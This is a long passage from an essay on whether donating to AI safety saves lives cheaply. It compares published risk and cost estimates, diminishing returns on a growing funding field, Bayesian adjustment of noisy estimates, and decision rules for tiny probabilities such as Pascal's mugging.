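Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, set out to be cautious. Surveys of experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 percent, and they assumed only 0.1 percent over the coming century. They also assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1 percent of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. Together these give

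0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk for $1 billion, and 10^-14 per dollar.

Greaves and MacAskill multiply this reduction in risk by an enormous number of future people. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion saves an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. Like the other two estimates, this assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would kill fewer people.

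| | Salamon, 2009 | Hundred papers, 2011 | Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 64% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of that risk removed | 12% | 30% | 1% |
| Cost of removing it | about $65 million (implied) | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected lives saved per dollar | 8 | 21 | 0.00008 |
| Cost per expected life | $0.13 | $0.05 | $12,500 |
| Chance that $500 is decisive | 1 in 1.75 million | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 200 billion |

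### Where a factor of 100,000 comes from

Salamon's figure is about 100,000 times as high as Greaves and MacAskill's. The largest single reason is that she puts the risk at 64 percent, which is 640 times their 0.1 percent. She also assumes the work removes 12 times as large a share of the risk, for about a fifteenth of the money. Multiplying 640 by 12 and by 15 gives about 115,000, and the smaller population in 2009 reduces this to about 100,000.

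The donor can remove the largest part of the disagreement by using her own estimate of the danger. Suppose she puts it at 5 percent, which is within the range that the broad surveys support. Salamon's other assumptions then give about $1.60 per life, and Greaves and MacAskill's give $250. The remaining gap, a factor of about 160, comes almost entirely from different guesses about how much risk a given sum of money removes. Surveys won't help her much with that question, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

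Their figure of 1 percent per $1 billion, which they present as a minimum, isn't obviously low. For pandemics, they use a figure of $250 billion for a 1 percent proportional cut in the risk. They call this very conservative, and the money would pay for better health systems in general, not the measures most likely to prevent extinction. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes that $25 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk of nuclear war. With a 40 percent chance of a war that kills 5 billion people, the cost is $1,250 per life. If AI risk were equally expensive to reduce, a 5 percent danger would give a cost of $6,250 per life, 25 times the $250 above.

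Some critics have suggested far smaller chances. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews asked how anyone could know whether such a donation lowers the risk by 10^-17 or by 10^-66. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) rejects the second number because "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". That seems right as advice about overconfidence. But someone who counts only living people doesn't need to choose between the two numbers, because even if $1,000 reduced the risk by 10^-17, saving a life would cost more than $12 billion. The choice matters only to someone who multiplies the result by 10^54 future people.

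### The price of a life in global health

Greaves and MacAskill compare their figures with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. GiveWell has since given a range of $3,000 to $5,500 for its top charities. If future people don't count, saving a life through AI safety is about three times as expensive as with nets on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. They assume that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, but it would have to lower it by about 0.003 to match the nets.

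A small change in the danger reverses this. If $1 billion removes 1 percent of the danger, AI safety saves lives at a lower cost than nets once the danger exceeds about 0.3 percent. Saving a life costs about $625 if the danger is 2 percent, and $125 if it is 10 percent. On these numbers, a donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably prefer AI safety, provided the 1 percent estimate is right.

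The comparison isn't quite even, because nets mostly protect small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, while extinction would kill people of every age. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* adds that the world's population is getting older, so a later catastrophe would take fewer years of life from the average person. In the other direction, an AI catastrophe would also kill the children whom the nets had saved. A student choosing a career built a calculator that allowed for those deaths and for the chance that advanced AI would soon have cured the children anyway. These adjustments raised the estimated cost of saving a life through global health from $4,000 to about $5,400. Corrections of this size make little difference to a factor of 160.

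Estimates in global health have been badly wrong too. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, a twentieth of what saving one with the nets is now thought to cost. But charities could count nets and deaths, and the estimates improved within a few years. Estimates for AI safety can't be checked this way, because nobody can count averted catastrophes. An unusually good estimate therefore needs to be corrected for how noisy it is.

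### A much larger field

Salamon's rate can't hold for large sums. At eight lives per dollar, the money that funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would save almost 15 billion people, nearly twice as many as exist. The return on each dollar has to fall at some point, and the field has grown so much that the return has probably fallen a long way already.

Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to AI safety projects, keeps a table of the main funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is expected to give $1 billion of the 2026 total, and the newly active OpenAI Foundation $250 million. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on AI safety, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it.

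The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The threefold rise in a year is partly due to missing data. The *AI safety funder bulletin* explains that the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only its public grants, and that the amount it gave privately was unknown. A few rows include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI. But the table leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research.

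The growth changes the donor's original figures. In those figures, the Institute's $500,000 budget was a hundredth of the whole effort, which put the effort at $50 million. If the effort now totals $3 billion, including earlier years, and everything else in her table stays the same, her $500 is one-sixtieth as large a share. Her chance of being decisive falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 600 million, and the expected number of lives her gift saves falls from 800 to about 13, or about $38 per life.

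Even that estimate is too high, because it gives her an *average* share. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000. The first people take on the most promising work, so each later person adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes the same proportion of the risk.

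Let R be the present risk, S the total that people have spent so far, and d the proportion of the risk that a doubling removes. If d is small, a further sum x, much smaller than S, lowers the risk by approximately

1.44 × d × R × x / S.

The factor 1.44, which is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, converts doublings into a rate per dollar. The effect of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so a donation of the same size does about a tenth as much when the field is ten times as large.

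This complicates Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which was about the next $1 billion in 2021. Other people have since spent that money. Suppose the total was $200 million when they wrote and is $3 billion now. Their billion would have taken the total from $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion, which is about 2.6 doublings, so a 1 percent cut in risk means about 0.4 percent per doubling. A new billion takes the total only from $3 billion to $4 billion, or 0.4 of a doubling. It removes about a sixth as much risk as theirs, so the cost per life rises from $12,500 to about $75,000.

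Those two totals are guesses, but the cost depends much more on d and on the danger. The table shows the cost per expected life for the next $1 billion after a total of $3 billion.

| Risk removed by each doubling | If the danger is 0.1% | If it is 2% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.4% | $75,000 | $3,800 | $750 |
| 5% | $5,900 | $300 | $60 |

If the danger is 2 percent and we use the 0.4 percent per doubling that Greaves and MacAskill imply, AI safety costs about the same as bednets. The student's calculator uses 5 percent per doubling, the lower end of a range suggested in a forum comment. He was least sure of this input, and he says it almost entirely determines whether all the field's researchers together lower the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points.

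The assumption of steadily falling returns may also be wrong. According to the 2011 post, the field was then very far from diminishing returns, because no organisation had the staff or money to produce much research. In a field that small, an early grant may have an unusually large effect by training the people who use later grants. Researchers today can also test their ideas on powerful AI systems that didn't exist in 2011, which could make a dollar more useful now despite the competition. And $1.85 billion is still tiny by Greaves and MacAskill's standards. They weren't sure their argument would hold if the world already spent 10 percent of its GDP on the best long-term projects, but that would be roughly 6,000 times as much.

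AI safety may receive a further $40 billion a year, depending on the stock-market listings of two AI companies (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood Research, a small research organisation, already runs on a $36 million grant, enough to have funded the Singularity Institute at its 2011 size for more than 70 years. If even a tenth of the $40 billion arrives, next year's total funding will be more than double this year's, and an individual's $500 will matter even less. It may still matter more at a good charity that large funders have overlooked.

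The money could also disappear. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has gone public and that several of the largest funders, including Jaan Tallinn, probably have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One relayed a language model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. A donor whose income doesn't depend on AI would then provide a larger share of a smaller field's funding, but probably when the danger was further away.

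## Correcting an estimate that looks too good

A donor who ranks charities by cost per life would put AI safety first because of the estimates of 5 and 13 cents. Those estimates also involve the most guesswork, which is probably not a coincidence. An estimate can look very good because the charity is very good or because someone made a large mistake in its favour.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky objected to multiplying a string of guesses and treating the product as the expected value, even when the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. He didn't object to maximising expected value itself. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, the numbers would favour funding the research.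 Karnofsky also worried about incentives, because if donors reasoned this way, a charity could announce that it worked on the cause with the highest estimate and then keep quiet about its results.

### Three good reviews

Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky found a formal version of this judgement on BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. The site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

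The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, the probabilities a person gives to the possible answers before considering a particular piece of evidence. Karnofsky calls the correction a *Bayesian adjustment*. It pulls an estimate towards what is usual for things of its kind, and pulls it further the noisier the estimate is.

Charities don't have reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out for him. It assumes that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let 0 stand for the value of an average charity, and measure other values in standard deviations, so that about two-thirds of charities lie between −1 and 1. Then

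adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance),

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose that a charity's estimate is 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted estimate is 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 5. If the error is 10, it is 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.1, and the donor has learned almost nothing.

This correction is much larger than the one people usually make when they try to be cautious. Someone might assume a 99.99 percent chance that an estimate is worthless and multiply it by 0.0001, which would still leave a claim of 1 million worth 100. But if the error is as large as the claim, the formula reduces 1 million to about one-millionth.

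The formula is only as reliable as the prior, as a commenter on the GiveWell post showed. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saved a life for about $100, and assumed that this described the top 5 percent of charities doing the work. If the cost of saving a life varied by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 percent of these charities, a typical one would save a life for $4,500, compared with $260 if the cost varied by a factor of only 10.

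### When a larger claim is worth less

Karnofsky developed the idea in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published that November. He assumed that the error in a back-of-the-envelope estimate is as large as the estimate. For an estimate of X, the adjusted value is then X ÷ (1 + X²), which rises to 0.5 when X is 1 and falls as X increases further. Several independent estimates that agree reduce the error, so the adjustment lowers large estimates less.

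| Claim | One rough estimate | Four that agree | A hundred that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Karnofsky found this natural. If his calculation for bednets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

Readers were less sure. One pointed out that, under this assumption, the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be the worst ever, because the error spreads in both directions. Toby Ord doubted that the error grows as fast as the estimate. If the error is only half the size of the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at 1, for a claim of 2, and then falls in the same way. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* gives some academic support for the general idea, citing a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who showed that the top performers can be a predictably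 bad choice when reliability varies enough between the options.

So the result holds where larger claims are less reliable. That is often true of rough calculations, but the size of a claim doesn't show how anyone arrived at it.

### Metawidgets

The most thorough reply is Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), written with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins with an example in Karnofsky's favour. A donor is considering a charity that invents "metawidgets", and nobody knows whether these are useful.

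| Value of the invention | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0: metawidgets are impossible | 0.4999 | 0 |
| 1: they repair printers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100: they cure lung cancer | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The modest possibility contributes 50 times as much as the extreme one. The donor then commissions a study that has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, it gives the right answer. If it fails, it gives one of the three answers at random. The study reports 100.

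If the true value is 100, the chance of this report is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Otherwise it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The report is therefore four times as likely if metawidgets cure cancer, and the ratio of the contributions moves from 50:1 to 50:4. The expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, although the study's estimate was 100. Three independent studies with the same result would change the ratio to 50:64, making the cure the larger contribution.

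Kaas accepts this reasoning but disputes the 1 in 10,000. If the cure had started with a probability of 1 in 100, it would have contributed about twice as much as the printers before anyone did a study.

### Whether very good charities are that rare

Kaas first warns that a donor may count the prior twice. The people making an estimate often know that most charities disappoint, and may have already lowered their guesses. If they share the donor's prior and have applied it properly, she should accept their figure as it is. Kaas does not think this settles the argument, because a badly chosen prior can do far more damage than counting one twice.

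His main complaint is that the normal prior practically rules out excellent charities. At ten standard deviations, the height of the bell curve is e^−50 times its height at the centre, or about 2 × 10^−22. In the example where an estimate of 10 becomes 5, a donor with this prior would have put the chance of seeing an estimate that high at less than one in a trillion. After seeing something so improbable, she should doubt her prior before using it to halve the estimate.

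Carl Shulman had objected on similar grounds in the comments at GiveWell. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives at hundreds of times lower cost than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done much more good than a typical project.

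Finally, Kaas argues that nobody knows enough to justify such a prior. Karnofsky relied partly on a person's general sense of how much their actions achieve, but that sense comes mostly from small events with quick results. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere shouldn't put the chance of a different colour in the southern at one in a million. Kaas also imagines a coin that always lands heads if people can prevent the loss of an enormous future, and is fair if they can't. A few dozen heads in a row would convince most people that they can, but overcoming a factor of e^−50 would take about 72.

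He uses asteroids as a real example. One as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, so the risk is 1 in a million per century. With world population rounded up to 10 billion, removing the risk for a century saves an expected 10,000 living people and a millionth of humanity's future. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact for about $100 million, so each $10,000 spent saved one expected life and a ten-billionth of the future. Kaas assumed that international aid saved a life for $1,000, so the asteroid work and aid do equal good per dollar if the whole future is worth about ten times as much as everyone now alive.

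The asteroid estimate is much less noisy than anything in AI safety, and it shows that a project with enormous expected value can exist. But nearly all of that value lies in the future. To a donor who counts only living people, $10,000 per life is an ordinary price. The example gives her no reason to believe that a charity can save a life for 13 cents, the figure implied by Anna Salamon's talk.

### A prior with a longer tail

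Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and said he had chosen it to keep the mathematics simple. He thought a log-normal prior would lead to the same conclusions. A log-normal prior applies the bell curve to the logarithm of a charity's value, so one standard deviation might mean a tenfold difference in value. *On Priors* considers the two most reasonable shapes to be the log-normal and the Pareto distribution, a type of power law, because most interventions do little and a few do a great deal.

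A log-normal prior makes excellent charities rare without making them almost impossible. Those few excellent charities pull the average above the median. If a standard deviation is a factor of ten, the average is 14 times the median. A donor who adjusts the logarithm of an estimate and then converts it back gets the median, which understates the expected value.

Suppose the error, now measured in factors of ten, is again as large as the claim. A charity that claims to be 1,000 times as good as the median is then worth 22 times the median, and one that claims to be ten billion times as good is worth 17 times. Karnofsky reported that the picture "didn't change much" when he redid his analysis this way. On these numbers, larger claims still end up worth less past a certain point, but the effect is much weaker.

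Karnofsky thinks what matters most is whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. Kaas replied with a Pareto prior under which the probability does fall faster. It gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a charity will save at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and a 1 in a million chance that it will save at least 100,000. The second kind of charity is 100 times as good and 1,000 times as rare, so evidence that favours it by ten to one makes up the difference. Good evidence is often much stronger than that. For example, a traveller who meets a friend abroad soon recognises him, although the odds against that particular person being there were billions to one.

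### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied to Kaas in the comments and agreed with the title of Kaas's post. He had never thought that Bayesian adjustment defeated existential risk charity as such. He thought it defeated a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make a difference. As in 2010, he was willing to pay for a tiny chance of saving a great many lives if the calculation was well supported.

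He denied counting priors twice, since he had presented the two ways of being sceptical as alternatives. He also denied that his prior made any particular event almost impossible, because it concerned how much better one action is than another once every consequence is included. Nick Beckstead had made a similar point. If humanity has a long future, saving a child from malaria may also affect that future slightly, for example through economic growth, so a project aimed directly at preventing extinction may not be astronomically better. Kaas had guessed that saving a life in a poor country might bring forward the settlement of space by 25 milliseconds. He thought safety mattered far more than speed, but conceded that indirect effects made the difference less than astronomical.

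Karnofsky also thought that Kaas was too suspicious of low probabilities. If someone says they will draw a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, a listener must give almost every number a negligible chance, but can reasonably believe the result as soon as the person names it. The point is right, but it also helps Kaas, because it shows that ordinary evidence can overcome a very low prior.

By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Institute, had written an article on beating the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to disappoint. Kaas agreed that no donor has to support the first charity to name a large number. The donor still has to compare it with others, allow for its optimism about itself, and check that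 more money wouldn't do harm, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that it would. The two sides still disagreed about how strong a charity's case has to be, and whether the Institute's met that standard.

### Making the correction once

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, describes a simulation in which speculative projects are as good on average as well-studied ones, but the errors in their estimates are four times as large. Without the correction, a donor who always picks the highest estimate picks a speculative project 93 percent of the time. She would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring those projects. The formula keeps 80 percent of a well-studied estimate and 20 percent of a speculative one, which removes the problem in the simulation, where she knows the size of the errors.

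In practice she has to guess it. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10 percent. According to GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), its analysts keep only 13 percent of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. They admit they can't tell whether this is the right cut. They also rejected a proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate of their cost-effectiveness, because they had already adjusted the inputs for uncertainty and would be penalising it twice.

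A donor can do something similar for AI safety:

1. State the prior: how much good she would expect from an organisation of this kind before seeing any estimate.
2. State the error: the factor by which the estimate could easily be wrong.
3. Adjust once, either the inputs or the final figure.
4. Look for independent evidence, and reduce the error only if she finds some.

Suppose she expects a typical organisation doing speculative work to save a life for $100,000, give or take a factor of ten. Her estimate for AI safety is $1,500, which is what a 5 percent danger and Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply for a field of today's size. That is 67 times as good as her typical organisation, or 1.8 factors of ten. If the error in her estimate is also a factor of ten, the formula halves the 1.8 to 0.9, and her median estimate becomes about $12,000 per life. The cost per expected life is lower,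 about $3,300, because the organisation might turn out to be excellent. That is slightly better than bednets at $4,000. If the error is a factor of 100, the cost per expected life is $5,200, which is worse than bednets.

Her prior matters just as much. If she thinks a typical organisation needs $400,000 to save a life, the nets are the better choice even with the smaller error. The $1,500 figure may already be conservative, since Greaves and MacAskill meant their estimate of what $1 billion could achieve as a minimum. She should replace it with her best guess before she adjusts anything.

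The 5 percent may need correcting as well. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity and is typically wrong by up to a factor of 100 in either direction. The researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. But much of that result comes from assuming that half of all threats have less than a 1 in 5 million chance of causing extinction, and nobody has any data for that assumption, as titotal says. The simulation is a reason to suspect that the surveys are too high, but not to divide them by 60,000. If she lowers the 5 percent for this reason, she should assume a smaller error when she adjusts the final figure.

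More evidence would help more than a better formula. With the error at a factor of 100, three independent estimates of $1,500 would lower her adjusted cost from $5,200 to $3,600, enough to beat the nets. But three calculations by people who read the same papers and borrow the same guess about what $1 billion can achieve would not be independent, and would add little to a single one. Karnofsky preferred to look for places where a charity's account of itself could prove false, and to raise his confidence each time it held up.

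## Deciding what to do when the probability is tiny

After correcting her estimate, the donor expects AI safety to save a life for about $3,300. With 8 billion lives at stake, a $1,000 gift therefore has about a 1 in 26 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. The same $1,000 spent on bednets has roughly a one in four chance of saving a child from malaria. She could accept all these numbers and still doubt that anyone should act on such a small chance of preventing the catastrophe. Philosophers usually discuss this doubt through the story of a mugger.

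### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

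A very short message can name a very large number. A common way to formalise Occam's razor is to give a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is. The stranger's story needs a long description, so its probability might be a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplied by 3^^^^3, that probability still gives practically 3^^^^3. The stranger can always raise the stakes much faster than the extra words lower the probability. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the calculation.

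Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and when the offer rises to 2,000 times the money he trusts it even less. The mugger then claims that he can magically grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is

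10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days.

He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Assigning a lower probability would not have helped him, because the mugger could have promised more. Anyone has to pay if they maximise expected value, set no limit on how good an outcome can be, and give the mugger the same nonzero chance of keeping his promise however large it is.

Pascal's original wager is easier to resist than a version with finite rewards, because its reward is infinite. One in a billion times infinity is still infinity, so a plan to believe in God only if your lottery ticket wins has the same expected value as believing now, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. When the rewards are finite, one of the stories will have the largest product of probability and reward, and a person who follows the calculation has to act on it.

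The general view behind Pascal's decision is *fanaticism*, which holds that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a new way to compare infinite prospects that is also fanatical, but notes that similar trouble arises with large finite numbers. A better theory of infinity may therefore not solve the problem.

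### Ignoring very small chances

Pascal could have treated 1 in 10 quadrillion as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small chances in 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, and later writers suggested thresholds. According to a summary of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that is the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, which most people that age disregard. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, lists Condorcet and another French mathematician, Émile Borel, among the many authorities who treated very probable events as practically certain. Bradley Monton, a modern defender of ignoring very small chances, thinks that people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

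A rule that ignores every outcome below a fixed probability gives absurd results when all the outcomes are improbable. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game of this kind. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and 10 million. You win that many dollars, or lose one dollar if it picks −1. The average prize is about $5 million, but each number has only about a 1 in 10 million chance, so someone following the rule would see no reason to play.

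The player could group the outcomes into categories such as "more than $1 million", which has a 90 percent chance. But then her decision depends on how she describes the possibilities, a problem that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers inescapable for anyone who ignores improbable states. A better method is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the far ends. The lottery then keeps nearly all its value, while the mugger's reward is ignored. But Cibinel (2023) argues that anyone who uses a precise procedure of this sort will either still reach fanatical verdicts or have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

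Another approach is to ask where the small number came from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as those of a lottery ticket, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is a credence that he made up under pressure. His evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from zero, which is a good reason to round it down, but that reason doesn't apply to the lottery ticket. The donor's 1 in 26 billion mixes the two kinds. It is small mostly because $1,000 is a small share of the field's spending, which she knows fairly well, but it also includes a guess about how much risk that spending removes.

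### Limiting the value, or the probability

Pascal could also deny that value can grow without limit. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, a small enough chance of even the best outcome isn't worth his wallet. But the limit has to be quite low to help him. At 1 in 10 quadrillion, he keeps his wallet only if nothing is worth more than 10 quadrillion happy days, about as many as 340 billion people would have if they each lived for 80 years. A trillion happy lives would then be no better than 340 billion. Saving a fifth person doesn't seem any less important when four are already safe, even though people get less out of a fifth ice cream than out of the first.

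It may make more sense to lower the probability as the promise grows, as Pascal did when the mugger was offering money. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a survey from October 2025, describes a reason the economist Robin Hanson suggested for doing the same with lives. If 3^^^^3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that you are one of the handful is roughly 1 in 3^^^^3. That tiny probability cancels out the enormous number of lives, and the mugger gains nothing by adding victims.

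But this reply makes the mugger's claim impossible to prove. Suppose he threatens a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) of people. If you start by giving his claim a probability of 1 in a googolplex, you would have to disbelieve him even if he tore open the sky in front of you, because it would always be more likely that your brain had malfunctioned. The same reasoning would shrink Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives, because hardly any of those people can live early enough to affect all the rest.

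### Caution

Being more averse to risk would help Pascal less than it might seem. Riley Harris, summarising the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, notes that popular theories which allow for risk aversion also tend to be fanatical. Someone who follows them may weight an unlikely prize by less than its probability, but a large enough prize can make up for that.

A commenter on the 2025 survey proposed Kelly betting, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a bet wins k times the stake with probability p, the gambler should stake a fraction

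p − (1 − p)/k

of her wealth. This is never more than p, so with a 1 in a trillion chance of winning she stakes at most a trillionth of what she owns, whatever the prize. Another commenter saw that this fails when the mugger makes a threat. A Kelly bettor hates losing almost everything so much that she would hand over 90 percent of her wealth to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of it, if the threatened loss were near enough to total. A donor who worries about extinction is also facing a threat.

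Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) starts from a much weaker rule, that we shouldn't choose an option if another *stochastically dominates* it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It is hard to see why anyone would choose the dominated option, but the rule by itself settles very little. It doesn't even require choosing a 50 percent chance of $1 million over a certain $1, because the certain dollar is more likely to yield at least $1.

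The rule settles more for people who care about the total amount of value in the world, because they are very unsure what that total is. Suppose that, for totals near the middle of the range a person thinks possible, each extra unit of value raises the chance of reaching the total by one in a million. Then:

- A certain gain of 100 units raises the chance by 1 in 10,000.
- An even chance of 1,000 units raises it by 5 in 10,000.
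- A one in a million chance of an astronomical prize raises it by at most one in a million.

If her uncertainty is wide enough and very extreme totals are not too improbable, the 50% chance of 1,000 units makes her more likely to reach any given total than the certain 100 units does. It therefore dominates, and she has to take it. Compared with the certain 100, the tiny chance of an astronomical prize makes her more likely to reach only extreme totals and less likely to reach middling ones, so neither option dominates and she may choose either.

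Tarsney's view matches what many people feel about long shots, which is that a person may rationally take them or decline them. The probability below which a long shot becomes optional depends on how much certain good the donor would give up and how uncertain she is about the world. Tarsney has suggested that it may be around 1 in 1 billion in practice. Her gift's chance of success is lower than that, so on his view she may give to AI safety or choose the nets. His argument doesn't apply if she cares only about the difference she makes herself.

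### The argument for paying

Wilkinson thinks that the ways of refusing are worse than fanaticism. Harris gives his main argument as a series of trades:

1. You have one unit of value for certain.
2. You swap it for a 99.99999 percent chance of 10 billion units. You have given up a 1 in 10 million chance of winning for a prize 10 billion times as large, which seems an excellent trade.
3. You make a similar trade again, for a 99.99998 percent chance of 10^20 units, and keep going.
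4. After 9,999,999 trades, you have a 1 in 10 million chance of a prize with about 100 million digits.
5. If every trade made things better, the gamble at the end is better than the certain unit at the start.

You can make the final chance as small as you like by changing the sizes of the steps. To avoid fanaticism, you have to refuse one of the trades or say that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Beckstead and Thomas set out the same choice in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call people reckless if they accept the final gamble, and timid if they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Anyone who is neither has to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

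Wilkinson raises two more difficulties for people who refuse to act on tiny probabilities. If you ignore chances below one in a million, you would prefer a chance just above that threshold of curing one person's headache to a chance just below it of saving everyone alive. You can avoid this by treating large and small stakes differently, but then you might accept a trade and refuse the same trade with all the payoffs doubled.

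The other difficulty affects people who limit how much value can count. How close the world is to the limit depends on everything else in it, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so a donor might need to study archaeology before choosing a charity. If she goes by her uncertain beliefs about Egypt instead, she might have to choose the nets even though she knows that anything she could learn about Egypt would make her prefer AI safety.

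Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments count against only the less plausible ways of rejecting fanaticism, and that the others are problems for fanatics too. He compares decision theory with classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds.

The St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli was trying to explain, shows the kind of trouble a fanatic can get into. The prize starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, until it lands tails. The expected prize is ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 and so on. Every term is $1, so the sum is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that for any finite ticket price, a version of the game that stops after some large number of tosses is already worth more. Someone who maximises expected dollars would therefore trade any sum for a ticket. But the prize is always finite, so whatever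 she won, she would want to trade it for another ticket.

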